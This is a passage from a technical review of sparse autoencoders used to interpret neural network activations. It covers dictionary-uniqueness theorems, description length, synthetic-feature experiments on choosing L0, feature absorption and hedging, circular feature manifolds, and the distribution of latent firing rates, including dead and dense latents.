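The coherence bound is so strict because it allows for the worst case. Projecting onto a feature's direction gives that feature's strength plus interference from every other active feature, in proportion to their overlap. If 33 other features were active at the same strength, all overlapping with it by 0.15 with the same sign, the interference would be about five times the signal. But random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036, and the signs vary, so the total interference would typically be about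 0.2 times the signal. Failing the coherence test is therefore weak evidence that a code is ambiguous.

### Unique dictionaries

So far the dictionary has been fixed, but an SAE has to learn it too. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, show that the same independence condition is enough to recover the dictionary, given sufficient data. Any dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly with k active units then matches the original, apart from the order and scale of its elements.

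This is easy to see for k = 1, where every input lies along one of the true directions. Another dictionary that also uses one direction per input must contain a direction along each of those lines, so one input per feature is enough to identify the directions. For larger k, the inputs lie in planes or higher-dimensional spaces, and the proof has to recover the individual directions from how these spaces intersect.

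That takes far more data. With 16 features and k = 3, there are 560 possible combinations of active features, and the main theorem uses 940,800 inputs. If activation strengths are random, 2,240 inputs are enough, or four for each combination. But with 16,384 features and k = 64, the number of combinations exceeds 10^180. These numbers of inputs are sufficient but not necessary, and stronger assumptions greatly reduce them. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results for randomly generated codes in which r directions need only about r·log(r) inputs, if at most about √r are active at once. But those results cover only dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions.

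*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary if each code has exactly k active latents, the reconstruction error is zero, the independence condition holds and the data are varied enough. TopK enforces the first condition, but real SAEs never reach zero error, and no dataset contains nearly as many combinations as the theorem assumes. Song and colleagues matched latents from separate training runs on language-model activations, and the average cosine between matched directions was about 0.80. That is substantial agreement, though the theorem doesn't predict how much to expect when its conditions hold only approximately.

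Chen and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for the smallest set of features that accounts for the data. The theorem doesn't require knowing the number of features, and it allows more features than dimensions. It does require a cap on the number of features in each data point, which is population sparsity again.

Nelson and colleagues weaken the independence condition so that it applies only to combinations of latents that occur. For a pair of inputs, the directions of the latents active on either one must be close enough to perpendicular that any code using only those latents has about the same length as its reconstruction. If this holds for nearly all pairs and the reconstruction error is low, separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes.

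The theorem also requires variety in which latents fire together. For example, for any two latents, there must be an input that activates the first and another that activates the second, with no active latent in common. A latent that fires on every input would violate this condition, because every pair of inputs would share it. Uniqueness therefore requires a little lifetime sparsity as well as population sparsity, although a latent that fires on 99% of inputs could still satisfy the condition.

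Two SAEs can learn similar dictionaries and still produce different codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. They also measured the effect on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 4,096 latents and k = 40. Matched directions from separate TopK runs had an average cosine of 0.81, but on a typical token the runs shared only about 23 of their 40 active latents. Allowing negative activations, which removes the need for pairs of latents with opposite directions, raised this to about 31. Adding a penalty that pushed the directions closer to perpendicular, the theory's main condition, lowered it to about 28. But the penalty made the codes more consistent when a separate algorithm, instead of the SAEs' own encoders, computed them from the same dictionaries.

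*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a less encouraging theorem. For a simplified SAE, with no bias and the same weights in the encoder and decoder, the best solution generally fails to recover the true features. In one example, three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions. The last two point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, which leaves an activation of (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's code is 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This code reconstructs the activation perfectly and is sparser than the true features, but it gives the strongest feature a value of 0.2 instead of 1.0 and the third a value of 0 instead of 0.8.

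In this model, recovery becomes exact only when almost no input has more than one active feature. This is consistent with the other theorems because Cui and colleagues assume that features sharing dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons. Two opposite directions are linearly dependent, as are any three directions in a plane, so the independence condition already fails with two active features. The theorems differ in how they assume a network arranges its features. Experiments with known features can't settle which assumption is right, because the experimenter chooses the arrangement.

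### Description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that sparsity is a stand-in for something better, the total length of the explanation. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend in two parts, the codes and the decoder that turns them back into activations. The friend needs only one copy of the decoder, so with enough data the codes make up nearly all of the total length. For each active latent, the message must identify the latent and give its strength:

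```
bits per input  ≲  L0 · (B + log2 D)
```

Here D is the number of latents and B is the number of bits used for each strength. Naming a latent takes more bits in a larger dictionary, so adding latents may not shorten the message even if it lowers L0. With 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, for example, doubling the dictionary shortens the message only if L0 falls to 62 or less.

For GPT-2 Small with B = 7, the formula puts a typical SAE between the extremes of sending all 768 neuron values and having a separate latent for every possible 128-token text.

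| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One latent per possible text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. With the correct sum, the SAE still has the shortest code, but its margin over the sparse extreme is much smaller. They acknowledge that the comparison also favours the SAE, because it loses 7% of the variance while the other two codes lose none.

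They then trained SAEs of different sizes on MNIST digits, all with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with a high L0 learned dots and fragments, and large ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Calling the stroke-like features the interpretable ones is a visual judgement, but it matches what Makhzani and Frey found when they varied k.

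Maximizing sparsity and minimizing description length lead to different ways of representing combinations of properties. Suppose two properties, A and B, each hold for 20% of inputs. An SAE could use one latent per property, or three latents that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both.

| | Two latents: L0 | Two latents: bits | Three latents: L0 | Three latents: bits |
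|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 1.51 |
| Both hold for 18% of inputs | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.22 | 0.96 |

Three latents are sparser in both rows, but they give a shorter description only in the second, where A and B nearly always occur together and a separate latent for the pair is worthwhile. Minimising L0 would split the latents every time, even when the split doesn't help a reader understand them.

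A similar conflict arises when one property implies another. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal and a quarter mention a bird. The sparsest arrangement has one latent for birds and one for all other animals. An average of 0.5 latents are then active per input, and encoding the two separately takes 1.62 bits. If the "animal" latent also fires on birds, the average rises to 0.75, but the encoding takes only 1.5 bits because the bird latent needs to be encoded only when the animal latent is active. In the sparser code, the obvious label "animal" would also be wrong, because that latent doesn't fire on robins.

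### Human concepts and the network's own computation

None of these arguments involves human concepts. Nelson and colleagues call consistency between training runs a "bare minimum", since two conflicting dictionaries can't both be right. Consistent dictionaries can still share an error, such as merging the same pair of features. Their results suggest that consistency is separate from how well features match human concepts. Across four SAE variants on Pythia-160M, a classifier detected chosen concepts from a few latents with 90.6% to 90.9% accuracy, although the overlap between active latents in repeated runs ranged from about 22 to 31 out of 40.

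Even a correct dictionary can look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that applied sparse coding to image patches after a random matrix had compressed them to half their size. The learned dictionary looked like noise, but averaging the original patches, weighted by each unit's response, recovered the familiar edge-like Gabor patterns. Someone who inspected only the units' directions, and not when they fired, would have missed these patterns.

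Short codes can be unreadable, as compressed computer files are. This is why Ayonrinde and colleagues require independent additivity as well as brevity, and they don't guarantee that an SAE's latents are the "true" factors behind the data. Having only 64 explanations to read also saves time without making the explanations accurate.

It is harder to tell whether the network computes with the latents, because ordinary SAE training uses only the activations at one layer. Two networks that are identical up to that layer and different afterwards produce the same activations there, so the same SAE fits both, with the same sparsity, uniqueness and description length. Yet one network may depend on a direction that has no effect in the other. To find out which latents matter, one has to change them and observe how the network's behaviour changes. Zhao recommends setting a latent to zero to see whether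 a behaviour disappears, and adding its direction to see whether the behaviour returns, but cautions that either change can push the network into states it would never reach by itself.

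## Experiments where the true features are known

The theorems describe which dictionary would be best under certain assumptions, but training may produce a different one. Checking this requires knowing the true features, which nobody knows for a language model, so researchers make synthetic data. They choose a direction for each feature, decide how often and how strongly it fires, and add up the active directions to produce artificial activations. They then train an SAE on these activations and compare its latents with the features they put in.

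According to the critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), researchers can measure how well an SAE recovers the true features only in experiments where those features are known, and success there does not establish that the SAE will work on real text. Failures are more informative because synthetic features are usually fixed directions that add up, which is the structure SAEs are designed for. An SAE that can't find them is unlikely to do better on a language model.

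### Rare features and superposition

This line of work goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small autoencoders to represent many features in fewer dimensions. As the features became rarer, the networks increasingly stored them in overlapping directions.

A network with two features and one dimension shows why sparse features can share a dimension. Suppose each feature fires independently with probability p and strength 1. The network can give the dimension to one feature and drop the other, which gives a squared error of 1 whenever the dropped feature fires, or p on average. Or it can store one feature as +1 and the other as −1, and set negative values to zero when it reads each one back. This gives no error unless both fire at once, when they cancel and the squared error is 2. The average error is then 2p², which is lower than p whenever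 p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the average error from sharing the dimension is one fiftieth of the error from dropping a feature.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) supports some of these findings with proofs. It derives upper and lower bounds on reconstruction error that are tight when features are very rare.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the experiment with 20 dimensions and up to 160 features. With more features per dimension, superposition dominated at lower sparsity. In the first run, 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition at the highest sparsity even with only 20 features, when there were enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. This happened because the network had not trained for long enough. A toy network with very rare features can therefore seem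 to use superposition when it is only undertrained.

### An L0 that is too low

An SAE is meant to undo superposition, but researchers have to choose its L0. Most treat this choice as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong features.

Their smallest experiment has five orthogonal features in a 20-dimensional space. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature, f0, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly.

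They then set the L0 to 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. They started this SAE at the correct solution, so any error had to come from training. Training still moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for f1 to f4 each gained a component of f0 but none of one another. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, these latents gained a negative component of f0, and when it was zero they gained none. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

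Negative components may be a bigger problem for language, where most topics don't occur alongside most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry, which might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

A larger experiment has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing rates that fall steadily from 0.345 to 0.05. The reported true L0 is 11, although the stated rates add up to only about 9.9.

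| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes features, with the most frequent features worst affected |
| 11 | all 50 features, correctly |
| 18 | some latents mix features, but many are correct |

When L0 is set below the true L0, the wrong dictionary can also reconstruct inputs better than the right one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. Researchers usually compare SAE methods by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. This result undermines that practice, because below the true L0 it would lead them to reject a perfect dictionary.

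### Why mixing pays

Two features and an SAE that can activate only one latent are enough to show the incentive. Suppose f1 fires alone on 40% of inputs, both features fire on another 40%, and neither fires on the rest. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it fires.

| First latent points along | Error when f1 is alone | Error when both fire | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
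| 0.6·f1 + 0.4·f2 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

When both features fire, the pure latent misses f2 completely. The mixed latent makes a small error every time but never a large one, which gives it a lower squared error overall.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend this to any number of perpendicular features. Let latent i lean towards feature j by a small amount ε. Call A the event that latent i fires and feature j is present, but the limit on active latents shuts out latent j. Then the average error changes at the rate:

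```
d(error)/dε at ε = 0   =   −2 · P(A) · E[ m_i · m_j | A ]
```

Here m_i and m_j are the strengths of the two features. The gain on inputs of type A is proportional to ε, while the harm on all other inputs is proportional to ε², so a small enough lean always helps. Therefore, whenever some inputs have more active features than the SAE allows, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum.

Taken literally, the formula predicts positive mixing between any two features that ever fire together, even uncorrelated ones. The five-feature experiment didn't find this, probably because the trained SAEs have biases, which the proof leaves out. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input. The latent then only has to correct for how much more or less common that feature is when the latent fires, and this correction has the same sign as the correlation between the two features.

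If the L0 starts too low, raising it later in training does not fully correct the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE learned the correct features when they lowered its L0 from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents were still wrong at the end when they raised it from 2 to 11. JumpReLU SAEs settled at an L0 near 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

### Finding the right L0 without knowing the features

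If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a component of 0.3 along f0 have a cosine of 0.09 instead of 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose measuring the average absolute cosine between all pairs of dictionary directions. In the 50-feature experiment, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was lowest at roughly the same L0 when they packed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made the features themselves overlap.

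They applied the test to BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. The similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. As an independent check, they trained classifiers on more than 100 tasks to detect labelled concepts from a few latents, and these also worked best at an L0 of around 200. They estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 is 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100.

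The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that a very low L0 harms an SAE on a real model, but weaker evidence for any particular L0. In layer 5, the similarity curve is nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the test mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in layer 12 seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, perhaps because one firing threshold can't suit them all.

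*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later experiment by Chanin that supports the same conclusion. Even with known features, the L0 that gave the most accurate directions differed from the one that gave the most accurate firing.

### When the right L0 is not enough

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave SAEs the correct target L0 and number of latents, and most of the SAEs still failed. The data had 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. In one version, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, the rates were heavily skewed, ranging from about 6% of inputs to one in 316,000.

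| Method | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, skewed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the count for BatchTopK, a feature is recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine above 0.8 with it. These failures were hard to detect from reconstruction. At equal rates, the three failing methods reproduced about 67% of the variance in the data, and at skewed rates all four methods reproduced about 71%.

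TopK's success is hard to explain. The number of active features varied from input to input, typically between about 16 and 24, so one might expect BatchTopK to fit better because it can vary the count too. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on every input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK's success does show that the data contained enough information to find the features. The classical independence condition also implies this, since 20 active features is well under half of 100 dimensions. The other three methods therefore failed because of how they train.

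When firing rates were skewed, all four methods recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. A recovery percentage counts each feature once, however rarely it fires, while reconstruction error counts every firing. At these rates, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. TopK's 43% recovery is therefore less of a problem for explaining typical inputs than for finding rare features.

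### A larger and more realistic test

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, combines several complications. Its 16,384 features overlap, their firing rates are skewed, and many are correlated. About two thirds belong to hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", where a specific feature can fire only when the general one does, and at most one of several siblings fires at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

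The benchmark measures how well each latent detects its closest feature, rather than a percentage recovered. Its F1 score combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires), and 1 is perfect. No SAE method exceeded about 0.88 at any L0 from 15 to 45. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The information was therefore linearly available in the activations, but the SAEs did not fully extract it.

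Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. Matryoshka SAEs scored best, although they reconstructed poorly here and had done badly in the experiment with 3,200 features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what is left of the input, reconstructed best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these SAEs reconstructed even better while their latents matched the true features less well, because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps.

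The studies can look contradictory, because the correct L0 gave perfect recovery in one and almost none in another. But they differ in much more than L0:

| Experiment | Features per dimension | Latents per feature | Highest firing rate ÷ lowest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 features | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | all recovered at the true L0 |
| 3,200 features, equal rates | 32 | 1 | 1 | 99.9% with TopK, almost none with the others |
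| 3,200 features, skewed rates | 32 | 1 | 20,000 | 43% with TopK, 7–9% with the others |
| 16,384 features | 21 | 0.25 | 800 | best F1 about 0.88 |

The first difference is how much the features overlap. The 50 features were perpendicular, so they did not interfere with each other when an SAE read them. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. With 19 other features active at similar strength, the interference on any one feature is typically about 0.44 times its own strength, twice the level in the 16,384-feature benchmark. Most methods failed at this level of interference even when all features were active at equal rates.

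Skewed firing rates then hurt even TopK SAEs, because a correct L0 fixes only the sum of the latents' densities. An SAE can reach that sum while its latents fail to represent thousands of rare features.

The size of the dictionary matters because an SAE with too few latents mixes the features that lack their own latent into the latents of correlated features. This is called feature hedging. In a variant of the 50-feature experiment with 25 latents, the cleanest SAEs had an L0 near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are active on average. Even these SAEs had mixed latents. The correct L0 therefore depends on the size of the SAE, and a narrow SAE mixes features at any L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing caused by a low L0 as another form of hedging, in which the SAE has too few active latents rather than too few latents overall.

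### Feature absorption

Hierarchies can cause a different problem, even when an SAE has a latent for every feature. In the earlier example of birds and other animals, the sparsest code kept the "animal" latent inactive on birds. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues show in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that trained SAEs do the same, which they call feature absorption. On the word "short", for example, an SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to its latent for that word and keeping the general "starts with S" latent inactive.

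They demonstrated this with four perpendicular features and four latents. Feature 0 fires on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all four fired independently, the SAE learned them perfectly. When feature 1 could fire only together with feature 0, latent 0 stopped firing on the inputs where feature 1 was present, and latent 1 learned the sum of the two directions. Adding up the densities shows what the SAE gains:

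| Latent | Density with one latent per feature | Density with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average L0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input perfectly, so the sparsity penalty determines which one training favors. The experiment used an L1 penalty, which makes the saving smaller. The combined direction is 1.41 times as long, so latent 1 has to fire at 1.41 instead of 1, but the average L1 still falls from 0.40 to 0.37.

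An L0 below the true value creates the same pressure without any penalty. In the earlier example with two features and one active latent, f2 never fired without f1. The mixed latent cut the error from 0.40 to 0.15 only because the calculation held the second latent fixed at f2. If both latents are free, they can reconstruct every input perfectly by learning f1 and f1 + f2, which is absorption.

According to *SAEBench* (2025), absorption is often partial, with the general latent still firing weakly while the specific one makes up the difference.

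First letters also allow a check on real models, because it is easy to verify whether a word starts with S. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

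Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. But SAEs with a high L0 didn't have clean latents either. The best detectors of first letters in Gemma 2 2B came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. That is well below the L0 of about 200 that the decoder-similarity test suggests for the same model, although the SAEs and the tasks were different.

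Absorption is hard to notice from the inputs that activate a latent most strongly, because the errors all occur on inputs where the latent does not fire.

One remedy is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) lets each latent have a parent and allows it to fire only when its parent does, so turning off the general parent would also turn off the specific child. These SAEs matched or beat existing designs on absorption. But the firing rule can't guarantee a meaningful hierarchy. In one case, a latent for political parties fired only when a latent for times of day and weekdays also fired weakly. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept.

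### A circle split into many latents

So far each feature has been a single direction, but some properties have values that form a continuous shape. For example, language models represent the days of the week and the months roughly as circles. A circle lies in a plane, so four latents can describe it exactly, one for each direction along two axes, but SAEs may use many more.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the SAEs divided the circle into ever smaller arcs, and the total loss kept falling slightly. A calculation for evenly spaced latents shows where the gain comes from. It assumes perfect reconstruction, with each point using the two latents on either side of it:

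| Latents | Average L0 | Density of each latent | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 2 | 8.3% | 1.01 |

The number of active latents per input doesn't change, so population sparsity measured by L0 stays the same. Lifetime sparsity rises sixfold, but only because the SAE has split one feature across more latents.

These extra latents could leave too few for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE that divides its latents among features to minimise total loss. One very common feature was a continuous shape on which the loss fell slowly as latents were added, and the rest were on/off features. With 100 million latents, the SAE found only about 3 million features, because it used most of its latents on the continuous shape.

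They do not know whether this happens in practice. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they probably do in real models, their SAEs stopped after about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a latent fires when its input passes a fixed threshold, which picks out a narrow arc only if all the points are about equally far from the centre.

A tight limit on active latents can also force an SAE to split a shape across many latents. If only one latent may fire for each point on a circle, keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it within 5% takes 63. If two may fire, four latents can reconstruct the circle exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves more generally that when fewer latents can fire than the feature has dimensions, the number needed grows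 without limit as the permitted error shrinks. It also proves that an L1 penalty favours extra directions even when a basic set suffices, but this second result doesn't cover TopK.

In the language model Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that responded to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the model's ring of months accounted for only 28% of the group's total activation.

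Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs on them with 512 latents and different values of k. As with single directions, an intermediate sparsity worked best. At about k = 4, a small, fixed group of latents described each shape. When k was lower, the shapes broke up across unrelated groups of latents, and when it was higher, many redundant latents fired at each point.

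On Llama 3.1 8B, with an L0 of 64 to 256, the SAEs spread each shape over far more latents than the shape had dimensions. For the shape representing years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. Such latents can be easy to label individually, but reading them separately would not show that the model places the years along a continuous curve. Bhalla and colleagues recommend interpreting groups of latents together. Similarity between latents' directions was a poor guide to which ones belonged in a group, and statistics on which latents tend to fire together or separately worked better.

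## How often features fire in trained models

Anyone who trains an SAE on a language model can count how often each latent fires, even without knowing the model's true features. Researchers usually plot the counts as a density histogram. Some latents fire on half of all tokens and others on fewer than one in a million, so the horizontal axis shows firing frequency on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

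### The shape of the histogram

Ayonrinde ranked the latents of Gao and colleagues' public GPT-2 SAEs from most to least active and fitted the Zipf curve on which he later based his firing quotas. The fit had an R² of 0.982, where 1 is perfect, and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000.

For a dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 32, his curve implies this histogram:

| Density | Number of latents | Of the 32 active on an average token |
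|---|---|---|
| above 10% | 31 | 6.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 342 | 8.7 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 3,425 | 8.8 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 28,970 | 8.2 |

Almost nine in ten latents are in the bottom row, yet each of the four rows accounts for a similar number of firings. The 31 dense latents are 0.1% of the dictionary but produce a fifth of all activity. The mean density is 0.098%, while the median latent fires on only 0.023% of tokens. A random sample of latents therefore poorly represents the latents active on a typical token.

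Measured histograms include more very rare latents than the Zipf curve predicts. On that curve, the rarest latent fires half as often as the median one, so the histogram stops abruptly on the left. Gao and colleagues found instead that the logarithm of density is roughly Gaussian, which gives a hump with a tail of very rare latents. Ayonrinde's Zipf fit also has a large error among the rarest latents, beyond about rank 20,000. He thinks these latents are underused and on their way to dying, but this explanation depends on the Zipf curve being the right standard. If the properties of text have a long tail of their own, a good SAE should have one too. The fit's high R² doesn't show that the Zipf curve is right, because sorted densities always form a falling curve, and many such curves fit each other well.

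Ayonrinde suggests two explanations for the histogram's shape. Concepts may differ in frequency as words do, or latents that happen to fire often early in training may get more of the training signal and come to fire even more often. The histogram would be informative about the model only under the first explanation. *SynthSAEBench* uses Zipf-distributed firing rates by default and cites Ayonrinde among its reasons, so it isn't independent evidence for the shape.

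Rare latents also tend to be less reproducible. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points and reports that latents without a match in other runs fire less often on average. Some histograms of firing frequency have a separate cluster of very rare latents at the far left. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), an early study of SAEs on a language model, describes one such cluster.

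Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, found that latent firing frequencies were roughly Zipfian in SAEs trained on retrieval models, which match search queries to documents. There was a pronounced group of saturated latents at the top, after which the frequencies fell less steeply than word frequencies do. The saturation may come partly from counting documents instead of tokens, as their ranking formula does.

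### Dead latents

A logarithmic axis can't show a density of zero, so researchers usually report dead latents as a separate percentage. This percentage tends to rise with dictionary size. In Ayonrinde's comparison, an Anthropic training recipe left 5.1% of latents dead in a dictionary of about 6,000 and 64.7% in one of 34 million.

Some latents counted as dead could simply be too rare to fire in the test sample, which is often ten million tokens. If the 34 million latents followed Ayonrinde's curve exactly, with an L0 of 100, the rarest would fire about twice in ten million tokens on average, and about 4% of the dictionary would, by chance, not fire at all in a sample that size. Chance therefore explains little of the 64.7% counted as dead.

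The model under study can matter even more than the size of the dictionary. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on models of text, images, proteins and DNA:

| Model | What it processes | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | text | almost none |
| AlphaFold3 | protein structures | 72% |
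| ESM3 | proteins | under 20% to over 80%, depending on the layer |

They trace most of the difference to the average activation vector, μ. Before the SAE applies its activation rule, the response of a latent with encoder weights w has a fixed part and a varying part:

```
w · x  =  w · μ  +  w · (x − μ)
```

Suppose one entry of x is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that entry gets a constant +10 and fires on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. A large average therefore produces both dead and always-on latents before training begins.

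Simon and colleagues measure the problem by dividing the length of the mean activation vector μ by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the initial share of latents that never made the top k, and of 0.82 with the share whose response never rose above zero. Subtracting μ from the activations cut the initial dead share on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%, which is good evidence that the mean was the cause. The main exception was Evo1, a DNA model, where about 58% of latents were dead after training even with the mean subtracted. Nearly all the variation in its activations lies along four directions, so few latents can make the top k.

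Dead latents reduce the number of concepts an SAE captures. On ESM3, a 2,048-latent SAE with the average removed had latents for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents had them for 73.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, had similar trouble with GraphCast, which forecasts weather on a global mesh of 40,962 points. In early trials with an L1 penalty, a small set of latents fired on every example and the rest of the dictionary went largely unused, much as in matrix B. With TopK, latents took longest to come into use in large dictionaries with a small k, and some of these dictionaries never used all their latents.

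Weather also shows how rarely a useful latent can fire. Tropical cyclones cover roughly one mesh point in 10,000. In an SAE with 4,096 latents and k = 32, the mean density is 0.78%, so a latent that fired only inside cyclones would be about 80 times rarer than average. The best cyclone latent in that SAE had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

### The densest latents in GPT-2

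At the other end of the histogram, Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in many SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The same ones kept appearing, whatever the size of the dictionary:

| What the latent responds to | Density |
|---|---|
| later positions in the text | about 40% |
| earlier positions, except the first | about 35% |
| the first position | about 30% |
| repetition, such as lists of dates | about 20% |

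The densities of all the latents add up to the average L0, so these four fill 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.25 of the active slots on an average token. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, 1,280 latents of average density would fill the same number. Gao and colleagues suspect that the two densest would fire more often if TopK did not cut off their weaker activations.

The texts were 64 tokens long, so only 1.6% of tokens came first, and about 95% of the first-position latent's firings must have been on other tokens. Its activation on the first token is large, usually between 14.6 and 14.8, while most of its other activations are much smaller and look meaningless. Gao and colleagues think these smaller activations are interference from other directions. Density counts all activations equally, so a latent can be dense mainly because of activations unrelated to its meaning.

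Raising k also produces dense latents. An SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512 has a mean density of 25%, so some of its latents must be dense. But Gao and colleagues also found many dense latents at k = 512 in larger dictionaries, where the mean density is low enough that no latent has to be dense. GPT-2 Small's activations have only 768 dimensions, and when k approaches that number, an SAE can reconstruct them well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on almost every token. The dense latents seemed noticeably less interpretable.

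### The case that dense latents are artefacts

Gao and colleagues often found two latents with nearly opposite directions among the ten densest. The first-position and repetition latents always seemed to have such a partner, and the latent that fires less often in each pair always looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjecture that these pairs result from a failure of optimisation, in which one latent fires where it should not and training adds a second to cancel the error.

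The labels of dense latents are another reason for suspicion. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists latents that fire on more than 90% of tokens. One is labelled as references to climate change but fires on over 96% of tokens, so at the very least the label is wrong for nearly all of the latent's activations.

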